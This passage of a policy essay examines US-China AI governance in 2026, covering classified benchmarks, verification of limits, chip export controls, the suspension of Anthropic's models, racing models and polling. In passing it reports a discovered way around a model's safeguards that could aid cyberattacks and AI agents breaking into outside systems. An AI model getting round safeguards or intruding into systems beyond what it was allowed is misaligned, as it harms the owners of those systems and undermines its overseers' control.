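The June order also makes parts of American testing secret. Agencies must develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. This secrecy makes sense because a public benchmark could show attackers which capabilities to look for and would be easier for developers to game. But Chinese officials cannot agree to use the American threshold if they are not allowed to know what it is.

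Governments that agreed on a limit to AI development would still need a way to check compliance. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht expects that inspectors would need access to confidential models and training processes, and oversight of where chips go. In China that would include smuggled chips, whose existence the government might not want to confirm. Even the amount of computing power used to build a model can be worth keeping secret, because it helps a rival estimate what it would take to catch up.

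Chatham House judges that China cannot currently accept verification that gives outsiders access to its models. It also thinks the United States has no incentive to limit its companies through a treaty when it could regulate them at home.

Secrecy is most harmful when governments might otherwise hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can hold back only if each sees soon enough when the other speeds up. A government that hides its progress to protect a lead makes its rival assume it is racing ahead, which gives the rival a reason to speed up and hide its own progress.

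Verification that reveals fewer secrets is possible in principle. Leicht accepts that the technical methods have improved but doubts that suspicious governments would trust the results. Some American export rules already require such checks. When the United States began considering sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in January 2026, it required an independent American laboratory to test the chips. Under a rule from November 2026, chip exporters are expected to keep records of how foreign data centres check who owns their customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

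Records like these could help inspectors find large training runs without looking inside a model. But the American government designed them to keep chips from China, and Chinese officials couldn't use them to learn what American companies are training. A treaty would need checks that both governments could use.

### Controls that shut out possible partners

The United States has repeatedly changed who may buy its chips or use its best models.

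| Date | American measure | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Limits on chip exports to most countries, which the government never enforced |
| January 2026 | New policy on the H200 and similar chips | Possible sales to approved Chinese buyers |
| June 2026 | Order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No access for any foreign national |
| July 2026 | Easier exports to the United Arab Emirates | Advanced chips without a licence for its government and certain companies |
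| November 2026 | Rule on remote access to chips | Licences for data centres that rent out enough computing power to Chinese companies |

The US government has defended both tight and loose export controls on AI as good for innovation and security. Gina Raimondo, the Biden administration's commerce secretary, said the Diffusion Rule would keep AI from adversaries while sharing its benefits with partners, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Nvidia replied that the rule would squander America's advantage. A year later, the Trump administration argued that selling the H200 chip to China would strengthen American technology, according to *News and Updates* (2026) from BIS, the agency that runs export controls. The administration still capped shipments of each chip to China and Macau at half the number that went to American customers (Federal Register,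 2026).

#### Foreign access to Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, ten days after the order on voluntary testing, the government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models. The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees, and to comply, the company had to disable the models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards that might help with cyberattacks. The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* reports that Anthropic considered the flaw too narrow to justify a recall.

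Two weeks later, the government let a list of trusted organisations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Fable returned to general use on 1 July. The administration had ruled out compulsory licensing for safety, but within days it used a compulsory licence to control foreign access.

Allies concluded that they could not count on American models. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the ban "a massive wake-up call". Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story, reports that an official from the United Arab Emirates wanted trusted partners to help design such controls instead of having them imposed. The European Commission asked for access to Mythos but insisted that its laws were "not up for negotiation".

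Chinese officials may respond in kind. Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism* cites reports that China's commerce ministry has talked with technology companies about banning exports of the country's best models. If both governments keep their strongest models at home, outside researchers will find it harder to test them.

#### The November chip rule

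Chinese companies cannot freely buy the most advanced American chips, but they could often rent them in other countries. A rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released on 16 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent company, in China, Macau or about 20 other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. That is less than a thousandth of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025, so the rule applies even to customers far too small to train a frontier model.

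Most exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, as do exports to the United Arab Emirates unless the buyers have prior approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The day before BIS released the rule, Singapore and the Emirates had signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States, promising to cooperate on secure supply chains. The rule treats both countries as places where chips could leak from the supply chain.

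The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. BIS credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of disagreement inside the government. The Treasury was therefore restricting China's access to computing power while its secretary led the talks with China on AI incidents.

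The leaders still met and Trump still announced "joint guardrails", so chip controls do not rule out all cooperation. They are probably a bigger obstacle to an agreement limiting development, because China would have little reason to accept a limit that kept it in second place, especially if the chip controls stayed.

Controls could also encourage cooperation, since a country might accept safety rules in return for chips, as Belfield proposed. But the conditions in the January and November rules cover who gets the chips and what happens to them afterwards, not how safely the buyers develop AI. The frequent changes also weaken the incentive, because a government that adopted burdensome safety rules to keep its access could still lose it at short notice.

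### Can safety help innovation, or a lead help safety?

Safety and innovation may not conflict, because people may use AI more if they trust it. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, about four in five people said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it had safeguards such as human oversight or independent checks. But people do not always act on such answers. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore, the heaviest users of AI, had no general AI law like the EU's. Good services and government promotion may affect AI use more than regulation does, at least before a serious accident.

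The ban on Fable is better evidence that clear safety rules can help companies. Anthropic's customers lost access to the model for nearly three weeks over a disputed flaw. If the government and the company had agreed beforehand which flaws were serious enough to stop a release, Anthropic might have fixed the problem earlier or avoided the interruption. But this is an argument for predictable rules, which could still be strict enough to slow innovation.

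A technological lead could help safety because a country that is well ahead can wait without falling behind. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leading team can be more careful the further ahead it is. The White House cut the review to 30 days, although even a 90-day review would probably have left American companies ahead, given how far Chinese models usually trail American ones. The longer review would also have delayed only a model's release, and its developer could have kept working on the next one.

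In June, however, the government interrupted access to Fable and Mythos and made OpenAI release GPT-5.6 in stages. Trump said around then that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot". The lead may have made these delays easier to accept, but they were short and did not slow the development of new models. To show that a lead produces caution, a government would have to announce how much of that lead developers should use for safety work, and no government has done so.

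### Leicht's objection

Leicht argues that no major AI power wants an agreement the others could accept. In Leicht's view, advocates of international rules wrongly treat the problem as one of coordination, as if a clever enough proposal could satisfy everyone. The table shows how two governments with different preferences might rank the possible outcomes, from first (best) to fourth (worst).

| Outcome | Government that wants a joint limit | Government that prefers a race |
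|---|---|---|
| Only the rival accepts a limit | 1st | 1st |
| Both accept a limit | 2nd | 3rd |
| Neither accepts a limit | 3rd | 2nd |
| Only this government accepts a limit | 4th | 4th |

Without an agreement, a government might refuse to limit frontier AI whatever its rival does, but still be willing to sign a treaty that bound both sides and that inspectors could verify. Another government might refuse the treaty as well. A government's refusal to act alone therefore doesn't show whether it would sign.

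According to Leicht, the United States is the second kind because it needs little from other countries on AI. It hosts most frontier developers and could regulate them itself. China could not lead an agreement because Washington would distrust anyone who joined. Countries with less AI have no leverage, and American and Chinese officials might see their proposals as attempts to catch up.

The argument about the United States holds for harms that only American companies could cause, but not for a catastrophe that any developer could cause, because a limit on American companies would not bind Chinese companies a few months behind them. An American government that feared such a catastrophe would need China's cooperation. Leicht's conclusion therefore depends on the government believing that the danger is small or that winning is worth the risk.

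Leicht also points out that governments disagree about how important AI is. India and the EU barely protested when the Diffusion Rule threatened to restrict their access to chips, which Leicht takes as a sign that their diplomats did not understand the stakes. By June 2026, European and Gulf officials clearly cared about access to American models. Their greater awareness led them to ask for more access, which supports Leicht's view that better information will not necessarily produce a shared goal.

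Slow negotiations make this worse. The AI Act began as technical regulation of products, but when AI became important to economic policy, national leaders reopened compromises that their officials had already made, and the act almost failed. An international treaty would probably take longer to negotiate, with more such changes in priorities along the way.

Leicht instead expects narrow agreements in response to particular events, and recommends preparing simple proposals in advance. Chatham House similarly sees a "fundamental misalignment" among the main players and thinks a crisis may have to come first, as Chernobyl did for international nuclear safety rules. Events in the summer of 2026 partly support this view. After AI agents broke into outside systems, the United States proposed an incident channel to China and six companies accepted audits, but no government agreed to a limit. Perhaps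 the incidents were too small to change governments' goals.

The incident channel also shows that Leicht's objection is too general. Neither government gains from mistaking an accident for an attack, so they share a goal, but they still face the coordination problem of agreeing on thresholds, staff and secrecy. Their preferences on limits to development are less clear. Trump wrote that both countries wanted to leave superintelligence where it was, but he rejected the slowdown that Amodei proposed.

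### How to tell conflicting interests from failed coordination

Governments reveal more about their goals when a country that wants a joint limit would act differently from one that prefers a race.

| Situation | Sign of failed coordination | Sign of conflicting interests | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival offers a joint limit with verification | The government accepts, or bargains over details | It refuses, or insists on keeping its lead | No formal offer |
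| A safety measure would hardly slow its companies | It adopts the measure alone | It neglects the measure | The EU enforces frontier rules; the United States relies on voluntary testing and has no federal duty to report incidents |
| Inspectors can check a limit without seeing secrets | It drops its objections | It finds new ones | Not yet tested |
| A rival slows down | It slows down too | It uses the chance to get ahead | Neither the United States nor China has slowed |

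Only the second situation has much of a record. The United States could require its companies to report incidents confidentially to the government without losing much of its lead, and the incident channel depends on such reports. It has not done so, which suggests that it gives safety a low priority, although Congress may simply be slow. The EU acted alone, but it had fewer frontier developers to lose.

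Polls help show whether governments that refuse limits are following their voters. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of Americans, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. When a 2025 Gallup survey asked more directly about the trade-off, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible.

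These results make it hard to argue that the American government opposes binding rules because the public wants a race. They don't show that voters would punish a government for racing, since people can have opinions about AI but vote on other issues, such as food prices. American views also don't represent those of every country. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found more excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America, and more nervousness in Europe and North America.

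Neither American question mentioned what China would do. A more useful poll would ask one random group whether the United States should slow down if China did not, and another whether it should slow down if China did too. If support were much higher in the second group, voters would mainly fear acting alone, and a verified agreement could win them over. Low support in both groups would suggest voters preferred to stay ahead. If support were high in both, American voters would accept a slowdown even without China, and the main obstacle would be in Washington.
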